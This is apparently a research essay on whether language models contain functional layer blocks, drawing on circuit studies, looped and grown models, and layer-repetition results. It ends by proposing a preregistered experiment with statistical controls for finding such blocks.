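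Most of the repairs probably weren't due to chance. The model had to produce a particular name, which is harder to get right by luck than one of ten answer letters. Also, in Llama 2 13B, moving a vector at the end of the prompt worked best when it went from an upper layer to a lower one, as expected if the model needed a second pass through the lower layers to use the knowledge there.

The evidence that the first answer comes too late is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average for failed questions and 8.9 for correct ones. In Llama 3 70B, it also appeared about two layers later for failed questions, but in two other models it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching could still help in those cases by giving the second step more layers.

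Back-patching shows how a repeated block could help, and could even look indivisible, without being a unit. In the example, repeating [i, j) gives the model the missing fact if

i ≤ 12 and j > 18.

The shortest such block has seven layers, 12 through 18. Repeating any single layer fails, as does repeating the block without its first or last layer. Repeating each layer immediately after itself also fails, because both runs of layer 12 still come before layer 18. But layers 12 and 18 contribute to different facts, and the layers between them may be irrelevant to both.

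Repeating a longer block would also work, provided the extra repetition doesn't harm the model, whereas a functional unit should lose its effect when the block is extended. In a 32-layer model, 182 of the 528 possible blocks contain all the layers this question needs. Another question might need only layers [15, 18), so longer blocks correct more answers until they include layers that can't be repeated without harm. The best block on a benchmark would then be a compromise between corrections and harm, and its edges wouldn't have to mark the start or end of any operation.

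Ng's GLM-4.7 example partly fits this account, since repeating a block helped only when the block was long enough, and slightly longer blocks still helped. The collapse at layer 46 would need another cause, such as damage from repeating that layer. But Ng tested arithmetic and emotional judgement, and nobody has shown that those tasks fail for the same reason as two-step recall.

### Different circuits for the same task

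Makou and colleagues tested whether each task has one circuit with a definite location, which would make all this evidence easier to use. They had five Pythia models copy a token from an earlier sequence, much as induction heads do, and varied only how common the tokens were. They used four groups of tokens, from rare to very common, and a fifth group that mixed tokens at their natural frequencies. With three samples of each group, they extracted 75 circuits across the five models.

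The program ACDC extracted the circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and only 15.4% of the connections found in Pythia 1.4B appeared for all five kinds of input. But two circuits for the same kind of input shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, barely more than the 36.6% shared by circuits for different kinds. Most of the variation therefore came from extracting a circuit again with a new sample.

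The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections that ACDC found for only one group of tokens improved performance on the other groups by 81–97% as much as they did on that group. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Previous-token and induction heads were part of this stable core. Makou and colleagues conclude that many circuits can carry out the same computation, and that each extraction returns one of them.

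Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a more extreme case in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. They used two methods to look for the heads that handle boundaries such as the start of a text. Each method chose 254 heads, but the two sets shared only 13. Removing the second set harmed predictions near the start of the text at least as much as removing the first.

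Jiang and Zhang saw this pattern in Mamba-2, which is not a transformer, and saw nothing comparable in the four Pythia models they tested. Their result still suggests that the first important set of heads found may not be the only one. If a single traced circuit seems to run from layer 12 to layer 18, another extraction could give different limits, so an apparent boundary needs support from many circuits.

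### Counting connections inside a block

One way to connect traced circuits with Ng's blocks is to count connections. If [i, j) is a unit, the connections of many circuits should be denser inside it than inside windows of the same width that start one or more layers earlier or later. For a circuit c and a window of w layers starting at layer i, let

D_c(i) = connections with both ends inside [i, i + w) / all connections in c.

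Averaging D_c(i) over many circuits gives each circuit equal weight, regardless of its size. If every layer has the same number of components, the comparison between windows of width w is fair because they all have the same number of possible connections. A unit should make the average peak at its first layer and drop clearly when the window shifts by one layer.

A simplified version of the indirect-object circuit illustrates the count. It leaves out the negative and backup heads, and connects every previous-token head to every induction head, every duplicate-token and induction head to every S-inhibition head, and every S-inhibition head to every name mover. Of the resulting 48 connections, the four-layer window [5, 9) contains 16, and the rest cross its edges or lie outside it. The windows [4, 8) and [6, 10) each contain 12. The count peaks at [5, 9) because two stages of one task happen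 to be close together.

The same peak would have to appear for several tasks that use the same operation to be evidence for a unit. It should also be higher than chance would produce given the number of connections at each layer. Circuits often have more components in the later layers, so a window there could look dense even if the model had no units. One control is to rewire each circuit at random while keeping the number of connections into and out of each layer fixed. Extracting every circuit several times and keeping only the connections found in most extractions would reduce the noise that Makou and colleagues measured.

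In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues train a filter that keeps or removes individual connections between components, including components many layers apart. The method recovered the correct circuits exactly in two small transformers built from known programs. In CodeLlama-13B, it reduced 3.88 million possible connections to roughly 1,500 without losing performance on a logic task.

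None of the circuit studies discussed here set out to run this test. Bhaskar and colleagues compared CodeLlama's circuits for two kinds of prompt and found that the circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's connections. But two circuits could share every connection without those connections being concentrated in a block. To test whether a block is a functional unit, researchers would need to choose the block beforehand from experiments that repeat or skip layers, sort the circuits' connections by layer, and compare the block with its shifted neighbours.

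## When block structure appears during training

In Ng's hypothesis, pretraining divides the stack into units, and repeating a block only reveals divisions that already exist. Research on training bears on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Training can build a reusable block when the design of the model demands one.
- Ordinary training leaves a middle region that further training can adapt to reuse.
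- Ordinary training creates several distinct units.

Ng's hypothesis depends on the claim about distinct units. The most direct test of that claim would be to repeat or delete every block at successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and to do the same with models trained from other random starting weights. None of the studies described here did this, so their evidence about distinct units is indirect.

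### Blocks that the design demands

A looped model runs the same layers several times in every forward pass, from the first step of training. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) compared such models with an ordinary 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters, training each on 250 billion tokens. One design, middle looping, has 12 layers and repeats only the middle block. Layers 0–3 run once, layers 4–7 run four times and layers 8–11 run once, so each token still passes through 24 layers.

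| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Perplexity | Recall of facts | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Whole stack looped twice | 12 | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Middle block looped | 12 | 24 | 7.81 | 11.0 | 28.3 | 56.5 |

The reasoning primitives are simple artificial tasks, such as finding the value of d after "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". The middle-looped model had half as many stored layers as the 24-layer one and beat it on these tasks by 9 points, although it was worse at predicting text.

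This is good evidence that training can build a reusable block when it is set up to do so. It provides little evidence about where a block would form by itself, because the researchers fixed its position in advance. They chose the middle because earlier work had suggested that the first and last layers play a special role. They report only one middle layout and leave the search for the best one to later work, so they didn't test whether moving the block mattered.

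A reusable block can be a single layer. Saunshi and colleagues trained a one-layer model to add three-digit numbers. When the layer ran 12 times, the model summed 32 numbers correctly 99.6% of the time, while a one-layer model that ran its layer only once never succeeded.

They also trained a 24-layer model in which each layer kept its own weights, but an extra term in the training objective pulled each block's weights towards those of the next. The score on reasoning primitives rose from 47.5 to 57.2 with blocks of four layers, 55.8 with six and 56.3 with eight, but only to 50.7 with 12. Blocks of four, six and eight layers therefore worked about equally well, whereas we might expect one length to stand out if language required operations of one particular length.

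In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a repeating block into a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens. The model scored higher on reasoning benchmarks when the block ran more times. But a built-in block doesn't always help. In *T²MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained 30-layer models with about 136 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Running the block [8, 22) three times gave an average score of 42.68 on seven benchmarks, compared with 42.83 for an ordinary model of the same size.

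Their own design did somewhat better. It takes the output of a later layer for one token and feeds it into an earlier layer for the next token, so the model reuses a block across tokens without running it twice for the same one. They varied the width of this block around the centre of the stack:

| Block | Layers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 30) | 30 | 43.36 |
| [4, 26) | 22 | 43.73 |
| [8, 22) | 14 | 44.01 |
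| [12, 18) | 6 | 44.14 |
| [14, 16) | 2 | 42.89 |

Blocks of 6 to 22 layers scored within half a point of one another. Cai and colleagues don't estimate how much the scores vary between training runs, so the six-layer block may have scored highest by chance. They also report that, at a fixed width, the middle was the best place for the block. Both results are more consistent with a broad, useful middle region than with a block that has exact boundaries.

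### Models grown by copying their middle layers

Growing a model means starting with a few layers and adding copies of the middle ones during training. Each copy starts with the same weights as its original and then changes separately. *From Growing to Looping* (February 2026) used two methods to grow models to 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, adding four layers at a time over about 400 billion training tokens. MIDAS divides the current stack into blocks of four and copies the middle block, while LIDAS copies the four layers at the exact centre.

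The grown models needed about 80% of the ordinary model's training compute and predicted text about as well. On reasoning primitives, the ordinary model scored 34.62, MIDAS 40.88 and LIDAS 48.02. The benefit was much less clear at 360 million parameters, where the ordinary model scored 30.04, MIDAS 28.42 and LIDAS 31.58.

The researchers then repeated four middle layers without further training, as Ng had done. On a task that requires copying words from earlier in the prompt, this raised the grown models' accuracy by up to a factor of two, while the ordinary model rarely improved. The first extra pass brought the largest gain, a second usually brought the score to its highest, and further passes often lowered it. On the other reasoning primitives, the ordinary model also gained much less than the grown ones or nothing at all.

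So at this size, the benefit of simply repeating a block depended heavily on how the model had grown. Ng's models may differ because they are much larger, but this result weakens the assumption that any pretrained model already contains blocks that are useful to repeat.

Growing can also make a block reusable without giving it fixed edges. Call the first four layers a, b, c and d. After one round of copying, the stack is

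a b c d a b c d.

LIDAS next copies the four layers at the centre, which are c, d, a and b. The result is

a b c d a b c d a b c d,

so the rotation continues even though the copied block started at c. Later training changes the copies, but the grown models kept a four-layer cycle in how much attention contributed to the residual stream.

In a perfect cycle, any four-layer block could run twice without disturbing the order. Repeating [10, 14), for example, sends the stream from layer 13 back to layer 10, which has the same role as layer 14, the usual next layer. Repeating three or five layers would break the cycle. The block's length would therefore matter but not its starting layer, whereas a unit in Ng's sense needs a particular start and end. The researchers repeated only four-layer blocks, so they didn't test whether length matters. They report gains for blocks starting around layer 10,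 which need not line up with blocks counted in fours from layer 0.

The paper also reports swapping middle layers in four kinds of model. Swaps damaged the fully looped model far more than the ordinary, LIDAS or middle-looped models. The fully looped model runs its four layers six times and has no separate first or last layers. Swapping pairs of neighbouring layers with each other produced the same pattern. The paper plots these losses as curves but doesn't state their size.

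The middle-looped model has a reusable block by design, since its layers [4, 8) run four times, yet it tolerated layer swaps about as well as the ordinary model. The swap tolerance that Lad and colleagues and others found in pretrained models therefore doesn't rule out reusable blocks. It is evidence only against blocks whose layers must run in a strict order, as in Ng's comparison to a recipe.

### Adapting an ordinary model to reuse a block

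Researchers can also teach a normally trained model to loop. Koishekenov and colleagues did this in *Encode-Think-Decode* (2025) with OLMo, a family of open models. The adapted model loops its middle layers a fixed number of times. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) call the resulting improvements modest and object that *Encode-Think-Decode* doesn't relate them to the compute used.

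*From Growing to Looping* used this method in the final phase of training, which had more mathematics data than the earlier phases. It ran a four-layer block twice and, for comparison, also gave each model the same final phase without the loop. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | No loop | [8, 12) looped | [12, 16) looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.61% | 12.59% | 11.75% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 13.34% | 17.36% | 15.47% |

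GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so looping [8, 12) gained 26 questions in the ordinary model and 53 in the grown one. The ordinary model's gain could be chance, but the grown model's is large enough to take seriously. The position of the block mattered less. Moving it by four layers changed the ordinary model's result by 11 questions, and the grown model did slightly better on reasoning primitives with the later block. The researchers tried all six consecutive blocks of four layers, and the third and fourth were consistently competitive. These results favor the middle of the stack, but steps of four layers are too coarse to show a sharp boundary.

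McLeish and colleagues altered their models more. They removed layers 4–9 of TinyLlama's 22 layers and kept layers 0–3 as the opening, layers 10–17 as the repeating block and layers 18–21 as the ending. Before each pass through the block, a newly trained adapter combines the block's previous output (random noise on the first pass) with the output of the opening layers. The number of passes varied during training, so the model had to learn to handle different amounts of repetition.

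The researchers chose the layers by experiment. In a small search on Llama-3.2-1B, training loss was lowest with early layers as the opening and later layers as the repeating block and the ending. In TinyLlama, their selection also beat one made with a pruning method that removes the least influential layers. Placement therefore mattered somewhat, but the results don't identify an exact boundary. When they kept all 22 layers and used an eight-layer block in the middle, the block must have been [7, 15), three layers earlier than before. Results on GSM8K and MATH improved only slightly. The opening and ending also grew by three layers each, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the block.

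In another comparison, accuracy kept rising as the repeating block grew from four to eight to ten layers, whereas a functional unit should lose its effect when extended. However, the rest of the model grew too.

The adapted TinyLlama scored 51.2% on GSM8K with 32 passes and 26.5% with one. Its matched twin scored 45.2%. The looped model has 27% fewer parameters, but at 32 passes each token goes through

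4 + 32 × 8 + 4 = 264

layers instead of 22, or 12 times as many. McLeish and colleagues report that their models also did better on mathematics at equal training compute. Sukthanker and Cameron's shorter fine-tuning, by contrast, produced no gain over matched twins at 4 and 9 billion parameters, so the benefit may not extend to larger models.

It is also unclear how much of the block came from pretraining. McLeish and colleagues trained two copies of a small looped model on about 120 billion tokens, one starting from Llama layers and the other from random weights. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, going from one pass to 32 raised the Llama-based model's score from 34.8% to 55.6% and the other's from 28.6% to 48.3%. The Llama-based model still scored higher after training, but repetition improved both by almost the same amount, 20.8 and 19.7 points. Pretraining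 seems to have supplied useful general knowledge, and the benefit of looping came mostly from the looped training.

Cai and colleagues adapted a 1.7-billion-parameter model to their token-to-token design. With the added path, the model scored 39.88% on GSM8K, compared with 35.78% after the same fine-tuning without it. The model reused layers 4 through 27 of 32, a block far too wide to identify a unit. These studies are good evidence that ordinary training leaves a middle region that researchers can adapt for reuse, at least in small models. None of the adaptations required finding a block with exact edges.

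### Looking for units in ordinary training

Evidence that ordinary training creates several distinct units is much thinner. The closest thing to a search for them is a measurement in *From Growing to Looping* of how strongly each layer depends on each earlier one. The researchers removed what layer s had added from the input to a later layer l, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how much layer l's own addition changed:

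‖gₗ(xₗ) − gₗ(xₗ − gₛ(xₛ))‖ / ‖gₗ(xₗ)‖.

If the stack contained units, each layer should depend more on other layers in its unit than on layers just outside it. The map showed a pattern that repeated every four layers in the LIDAS and looped models, but no clear structure in the ordinary model.

This is evidence against units forming spontaneously, because the same measurement detected the structure created by growing and looping. But it comes from one ordinary 24-layer model, and Ng expects clear divisions mainly in larger ones. The map also records only the largest effect across all prompts and tokens, which could hide dependencies specific to one operation. Even the built-in blocks were not self-contained, since one layer in each group of four depended directly on most of the layers before it, including those in other groups.

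In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the ordinary training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model had 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on four simple tasks, including Wang and colleagues' indirect-object task.

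Models of different sizes acquired the important heads after similar numbers of tokens. Most had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion, at about the time the models learned the task. If these heads make up units, the units should begin to form in the first 3% of training.

Some heads later changed roles. In the 12-layer model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens, stopped at 30 billion, and works as an induction head in the finished model. The main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", was in layer 5 until late in training, when a head in layer 11 replaced it.

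The algorithm for the indirect-object task was much more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of three steps: finding the repeated name, steering later heads away from it, and producing the other name. Each step's share generally stayed above 50%, and the final step's above 70%. The shares didn't shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

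Training can therefore preserve the order of an operation's steps while moving some of the computation to other layers. This fits poorly with Ng's proposal, which needs units to have boundaries at particular layers. Some of the apparent change in the circuits could come from re-extracting them at each checkpoint, a problem that Makou and colleagues later measured, but separate tests of each head's behaviour also showed heads changing roles.

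Two findings favour Ng's account. Circuits in larger models changed less during training, so their locations may be more settled in the models he studied. And in the finished 160-million-parameter model, most of the indirect-object circuit lies in consecutive layers, with induction heads in layers 4 and 5, S-inhibition heads in layers 6 and 7, and name movers in layers 8 to 10. But the circuit also needs a previous-token head in layer 2, and layers 4 to 10 make up more than half of the model. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks could give different results.

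Comparing models trained from different random starting weights would answer a separate question, whether blocks form in the same place in every model. In Nguyen and colleagues' image networks, the blocks of similar layers moved when the starting weights changed. Ng's hypothesis could still hold if the same happened in language models, because it requires each model to have units but doesn't require them to be in the same place across models. The hypothesis would be harder to defend if the best block to repeat kept moving between late checkpoints of one model while that model's scores stayed the same.

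## An experiment that could identify units

Nobody has yet measured a block's order, edges and recurrence together in one model. The protocol below is a proposal for doing so. It suits a dense model such as Qwen2-72B, the 80-layer model in which Ng found his first block. Mixture-of-experts models are a poor place to start, because a second pass through the block may use different experts.

The experimenters would publish their predictions before the first run. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists ten example steps for auditing a patching experiment, and it also puts the target behaviour and the hypotheses first. Jiang and Zhang's study of Mamba models shows why this helps. They predicted that the components picked out by at least three of four measures would overlap with those picked out by their own probe, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlaps were between 0.07 and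 0.15. Chance would give about 0.05, so without the written prediction these figures could have been mistaken for agreement.

### What to score

Each task needs thousands of new questions, so a program should generate them. The unaltered model should answer roughly half of them correctly, so that its accuracy can rise or fall. A reasonable set of tasks would be sums in digits, the same sums in words, two-step factual questions, and copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The two kinds of sum should need the same operation and therefore share block edges. Copying probably needs a different operation. The experimenters have to commit in advance to which tasks they expect to share edges.

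The main score would be the log-probability of the correct answer after a fixed opening such as "The answer is". Log-probability can change on every question, while accuracy changes only when the model switches between a right and a wrong answer. The fixed opening also stops a repeat from improving the score just by fixing the answer's format. For multiple-choice questions, the score should be averaged over several orderings of the options, because Westerhoff and colleagues found that many successful programs favoured a letter rather than the content of an answer.

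Scoring a fixed answer also reduces the computation needed for the sweep. The experimenters can store the residual stream after every layer of the ordinary pass and begin each altered run where the second pass begins. Averaged over all 3,240 blocks, this cuts the number of layer runs per question from 107 to 54.

An alteration can improve log-probability just by making the model's predictions less confident, as Sukthanker and Cameron found on Qwen3-1.7B. A search using plain perplexity found a loop that lowered perplexity by 17.1%, but raising the unaltered model's temperature, which only reduces confidence, lowered it by 27.4%. With each model at its own best temperature, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2% worse than the original's. The looped model also scored 59.2% on MATH-500, compared with 68.2% for the original. Every altered model therefore needs its own temperature, fitted on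 questions not used elsewhere in the experiment.

The experiment still needs accuracy as a second score. Sukthanker and Cameron chose loops by temperature-corrected perplexity. Those loops improved this perplexity at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but clearly improved benchmark accuracy only at 8 billion. The altered and unaltered models should run on the same batches, because grouping the questions differently changed MATH-500 scores by up to 1.2 points.

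On some questions, the model would write its answer freely. If a repeat helps with these free answers but not after the fixed opening, it has probably repaired the output.

### The order contrast and the interaction score

Let G_block(B) be the gain from repeating block B block-wise (A B A B), and G_layer(B) the gain from repeating it layer-wise (A A B B). The order contrast is

C(B) = G_block(B) − G_layer(B).

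A positive contrast means the order matters. Chen and colleagues used damped loops to compare the two orders, but testing the hypothesis requires the same comparison using plain repeats.

Let G(l) be the gain from repeating layer l alone. The interaction score is

I(B) = G_block(B) − Σ G(l),

with the sum over all layers in B. It is positive when the block gains more than its layers do separately. Jiang and Zhang made a similar comparison when they disabled two sets of heads, separately and together. For one kind of prediction, the joint damage exceeded the sum of the separate damages.

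The table works out both measures for layers 10, 11 and 12. All the gains are invented, in units of log-probability.

| Invented case | Layer 10 alone | Layer 11 alone | Layer 12 alone | Block-wise | Layer-wise | Order contrast | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered operation | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Separate contributions | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
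| Combined threshold | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.14 |

The three blocks have the same gain, so an ordinary sweep could not distinguish them. In the last case, the interaction score is high even though the order makes no difference. This can happen without any operation that spans several layers. Suppose the correct answer's score is 1.5 below a wrong answer's, and repeating either of two layers raises it by 1. Neither repeat alone changes the model's choice, but the two together do, so accuracy shows an interaction even though the layers' contributions to the score just add.

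Log-probability can distort the sum too, because it has little room to rise when the model is nearly certain of the correct answer. The experimenters should therefore repeat the calculation with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. With two options, the log-odds equal the correct option's logit minus the other's. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* gives this logit difference as an example of a better metric than raw probability.

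A positive order contrast is not enough to show that a block is a unit. In the earlier John Lennon example, the contrast for [12, 19) would be positive, even though the second pass needs only layer 12.

An omission test would reveal this. The experimenters run the block normally, then rerun it once for each layer, leaving that layer out. If the block is a unit, every omission should remove most of the gain. In the recall example, leaving out any one of layers 13 to 18 would make no difference.

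### Controls

The most important control is the doubling test proposed earlier, in which the block runs once and the next layer receives x + 2F(x). Other multiples of F(x), such as 1.5 and 3, are worth trying on the development questions, because a second pass through the block may add more or less than the first.

Another control replaces what the second pass adds with a random vector of the same length at every token. This may be too weak a test, however, because later layers may be insensitive to a random direction. A stricter control uses what the second pass adds on a different question. That vector has a natural size and direction but the wrong content, so it would show whether the repeat helps merely by disturbing the model in a typical way. Thirty random draws, the number that Jiang and Zhang used for their main comparisons with random heads, would show how much the result varies.

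The experiment also needs to compare the candidate block with every other block of the same width. But neighbouring seven-layer windows share six of their layers, so five good windows in a row may be a single finding.

The method must also find a block whose edges are already known. Sukthanker and Cameron trained a small model that could serve as a positive control. Its core, apparently layers 4–7 as in their main looped model, ran a random number of times per batch. If the core runs only once, the model looks like an ordinary stack, and a sweep should identify [4, 8) as a block. The matched twin without a loop is the negative control. If the sweep found equally sharp edges at layers 4 and 8 in the twin, the edges could not be due to the loop.

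This model has only 113 million parameters and scored 28.2% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, so the test would have to use ordinary text and simple copying tasks. The test works only if a second pass through the core helps. It is also not a good check on the order contrast, because a built-in block can tolerate layer swaps. Swaps damaged fully looped models far more, so those models are better for that check.

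### Why the best of 3,240 blocks looks good

Suppose that repeating a block never helps on average but changes the outcome on 10% of questions, half for the better and half for the worse. (In XpressAI's test of function calls, 66 of 1,006 outcomes changed.) With n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(0.10/n),

or 1.4 points for 500 questions. The highest of 3,240 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average about 3.6 standard errors above the mean. The winning block would therefore appear to gain 5 points although no block does anything. Overlap between blocks makes the real figure somewhat lower.

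The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0000154, so a gain has to exceed 4.32 standard errors. For a gain of 2 points to reach this threshold, the sweep needs

n = 4.32² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 4,700 questions.

As a check, 470 of the 4,700 answers would change, 282 for the better and 188 for the worse. McNemar's test, which Sukthanker and Cameron used for their frozen loop, counts only the changed answers:

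(282 − 188)/√470 ≈ 4.3.

But 4,700 questions give only an even chance of detecting the gain, because half of all samples will show a gain smaller than the true 2 points. An 80% chance requires replacing 4.32 with 4.32 + 0.84, which raises the number of questions to about 6,700. The experiment would have to test every block on all of them.

Jiang and Zhang did not correct for multiple comparisons across their whole grid of experiments, arguing that their main claims rested on comparisons fixed in advance. That is reasonable for a few planned comparisons, but picking the best of thousands of blocks requires a correction.

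### A two-stage search

A design that needs less compute has two stages. The screening stage runs all 3,240 blocks on one set of questions and keeps the best 100. The confirmation stage tests those 100 on new questions, where a gain has to exceed only 3.48 standard errors. This second test does not use the screening scores, so luck in screening cannot inflate its results.

Screening with too few questions would eliminate the block before confirmation. With 500 questions scored by accuracy, a true gain of 2 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so the block would probably miss the top 100. With 2,000 questions, it would make the top 100 about 83% of the time if no other block had an effect.

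Measuring log-probability instead of accuracy could reduce that number. If a pilot shows that the average change in log-probability, relative to its spread, is twice that of accuracy, 500 questions would give the same statistical power as 2,000 scored by accuracy. The last row below depends on this assumption.

| Design | Screening | Confirmation | Block-question runs | Chance of finding a 2-point gain |
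|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, accuracy | – | 3,240 blocks, 6,200 questions | 20 million | 75% |
| Two stages, accuracy | 3,240 blocks, 2,000 questions | 100 blocks, 5,700 questions | 7 million | 75% |
| Two stages, log-probability for screening | 3,240 blocks, 500 questions | 100 blocks, 5,700 questions | 2.2 million | 75% |

Holm's method, which Sukthanker and Cameron used for several comparisons, would make the confirmation stage slightly more sensitive without weakening its control of false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The confirmation stage should also include some randomly chosen blocks from the middle of the stack, which Ng's re-measurement lacked.

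Testing Ng's own block, [45, 52), requires no search because he named it in advance. At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about 2,000 new questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain from the block. However, the leaderboard average rose by only 1.14 points, and detecting a 1-point gain would take nearly 8,000 questions. This is probably still the best place to start. The same questions could also test the four blocks one layer longer or shorter, the order contrast and the doubled contribution.

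### Estimating the edges

The best-scoring block is a poor estimate of where a unit starts and ends, because neighbouring blocks may score nearly as well. For each confirmed candidate, the experimenters would move each edge by up to three layers in either direction and test the resulting 49 blocks on a third set of questions.

The experimenters should treat every block whose score is not reliably below the best as plausible, rather than pick a single winner. If these blocks start anywhere from layer 24 to layer 27, the experiment locates the lower edge only to within four layers. The experimenters can estimate how far apart two equally good blocks can score by chance by resampling the questions many times, keeping each question's 49 results together.

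Comparing neighbouring blocks takes fewer questions than detecting the original gain, because their outcomes should differ less often. If [45, 52) and [45, 53) gave different outcomes on 4% of 5,700 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 0.26 points. A one-point drop at the edge would then be almost four standard errors.

Garcia recommends checking whether an experiment has enough prompts by ranking the candidates, doubling the number of prompts, and ranking the candidates again. If the order changes much, the experiment needs more prompts. In GPT-2 Medium, rankings of layer pairs from 20 and 100 prompts had a correlation of 0.92.

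### Do different interventions agree?

Garcia's results showed that different interventions can rank the same layers differently, so the size of an effect may vary between interventions without counting against units. The effect's location should stay the same, however, because a unit's first and last layers do not depend on which intervention is used.

The skipping test would check the prediction about deleting half of a unit. On tasks that do not need the candidate block's operation, the experimenters would delete its layers one at a time from either end, then do the same to other blocks of the same width for comparison.

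Patching can locate an operation without repeating any layer within a pass. Experimenters run two prompts that differ in one number, such as 23 + 45 and 23 + 62. They then run the second prompt again, replacing what a chosen block adds to the stream with what it added in the first, and record how far the answer moves from 85 towards 68. If a group of layers is a unit, the answer should hardly move while the chosen block covers only part of the group, then move sharply once the block covers all of it. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual practice of repeating such tests across layers, token positions and prompt pairs.

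The way researchers corrupt a prompt affects the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some methods push a model into unfamiliar states, and recommends replacing tokens with similar ones, as the two sums do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also discusses pitfalls in choosing a metric, so the patching test should use log-odds as well as accuracy.

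The experiment should patch in both directions, corrupting components and restoring them. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, corrupting one may have no effect, even though restoring just one may fully recover the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) links the direction of patching to such "OR" arrangements. Counting the traced connections inside the block would add a measurement that doesn't alter the layers.

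Some edges will agree by chance. If an edge could fall at any of 40 middle layers, two unrelated estimates would be within one layer of each other 7.5% of the time, and both edges of a block would match this closely about 0.6% of the time. This calculation applies only inside the middle region, since every intervention may show an edge at the end of the input stage.

The same edges should recur across tasks that share an operation, and across late checkpoints of one model while its scores stay steady. Models trained from different random seeds may have their units at different layers, so they need a looser test that compares how sharp and repeatable the edges are within each model.

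### Rules for deciding

A statistically insignificant result does not prove that an effect is absent. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, Sukthanker and Cameron's looped 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.4 points above its twin, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +2.7. They called two models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay within ±2 points, and this one did not.

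A contrast would count as absent only if its whole 90% interval lies between minus half and plus half of the block-wise gain. A 2-point margin would be useless in a search for 2-point gains. Half is arbitrary, but the experimenters must fix some value before they see the data. They apply the rules to questions they did not use to choose the block.

| View | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
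| Indivisible units | Layer-wise repetition and doubling each give less than half of the block-wise gain. Moving an edge by one layer, or omitting any layer from the second pass, removes at least half of it. Edges agree within one layer across related tasks and interventions. |
| Gradual refinement | Most middle layers help when repeated alone. The order contrast and interaction score are absent, and gains grow smoothly with the width of the block. |
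| A few broad stages | Shifted windows inside the middle region do about equally well. Sharp losses occur only at the same few limits on every task. |
| Overlapping circuits | The order contrast is positive, but the second pass can omit some layers without loss. Edges are sharp on single tasks and differ between tasks. |
| Output repair | The gain appears in free answers but not after a fixed opening, or disappears on questions where the unaltered model already gave a usable answer. |

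If doubling matches the true repeat, that is evidence against units, but it could mean either refinement or a contribution that was too weak. Results that fit no row, or fit only parts of several, would be inconclusive.

Finding no units would justify rejecting the hypothesis only if the method had first recovered [4, 8) in the positive control and the experiment had a good chance of detecting gains of the size that Ng reported. If both held and no block in Qwen2-72B met the conditions for a unit, that would be strong evidence against units of that strength in that model, on the tasks tested. The model could still have a block dedicated to an operation that none of the tasks needed.
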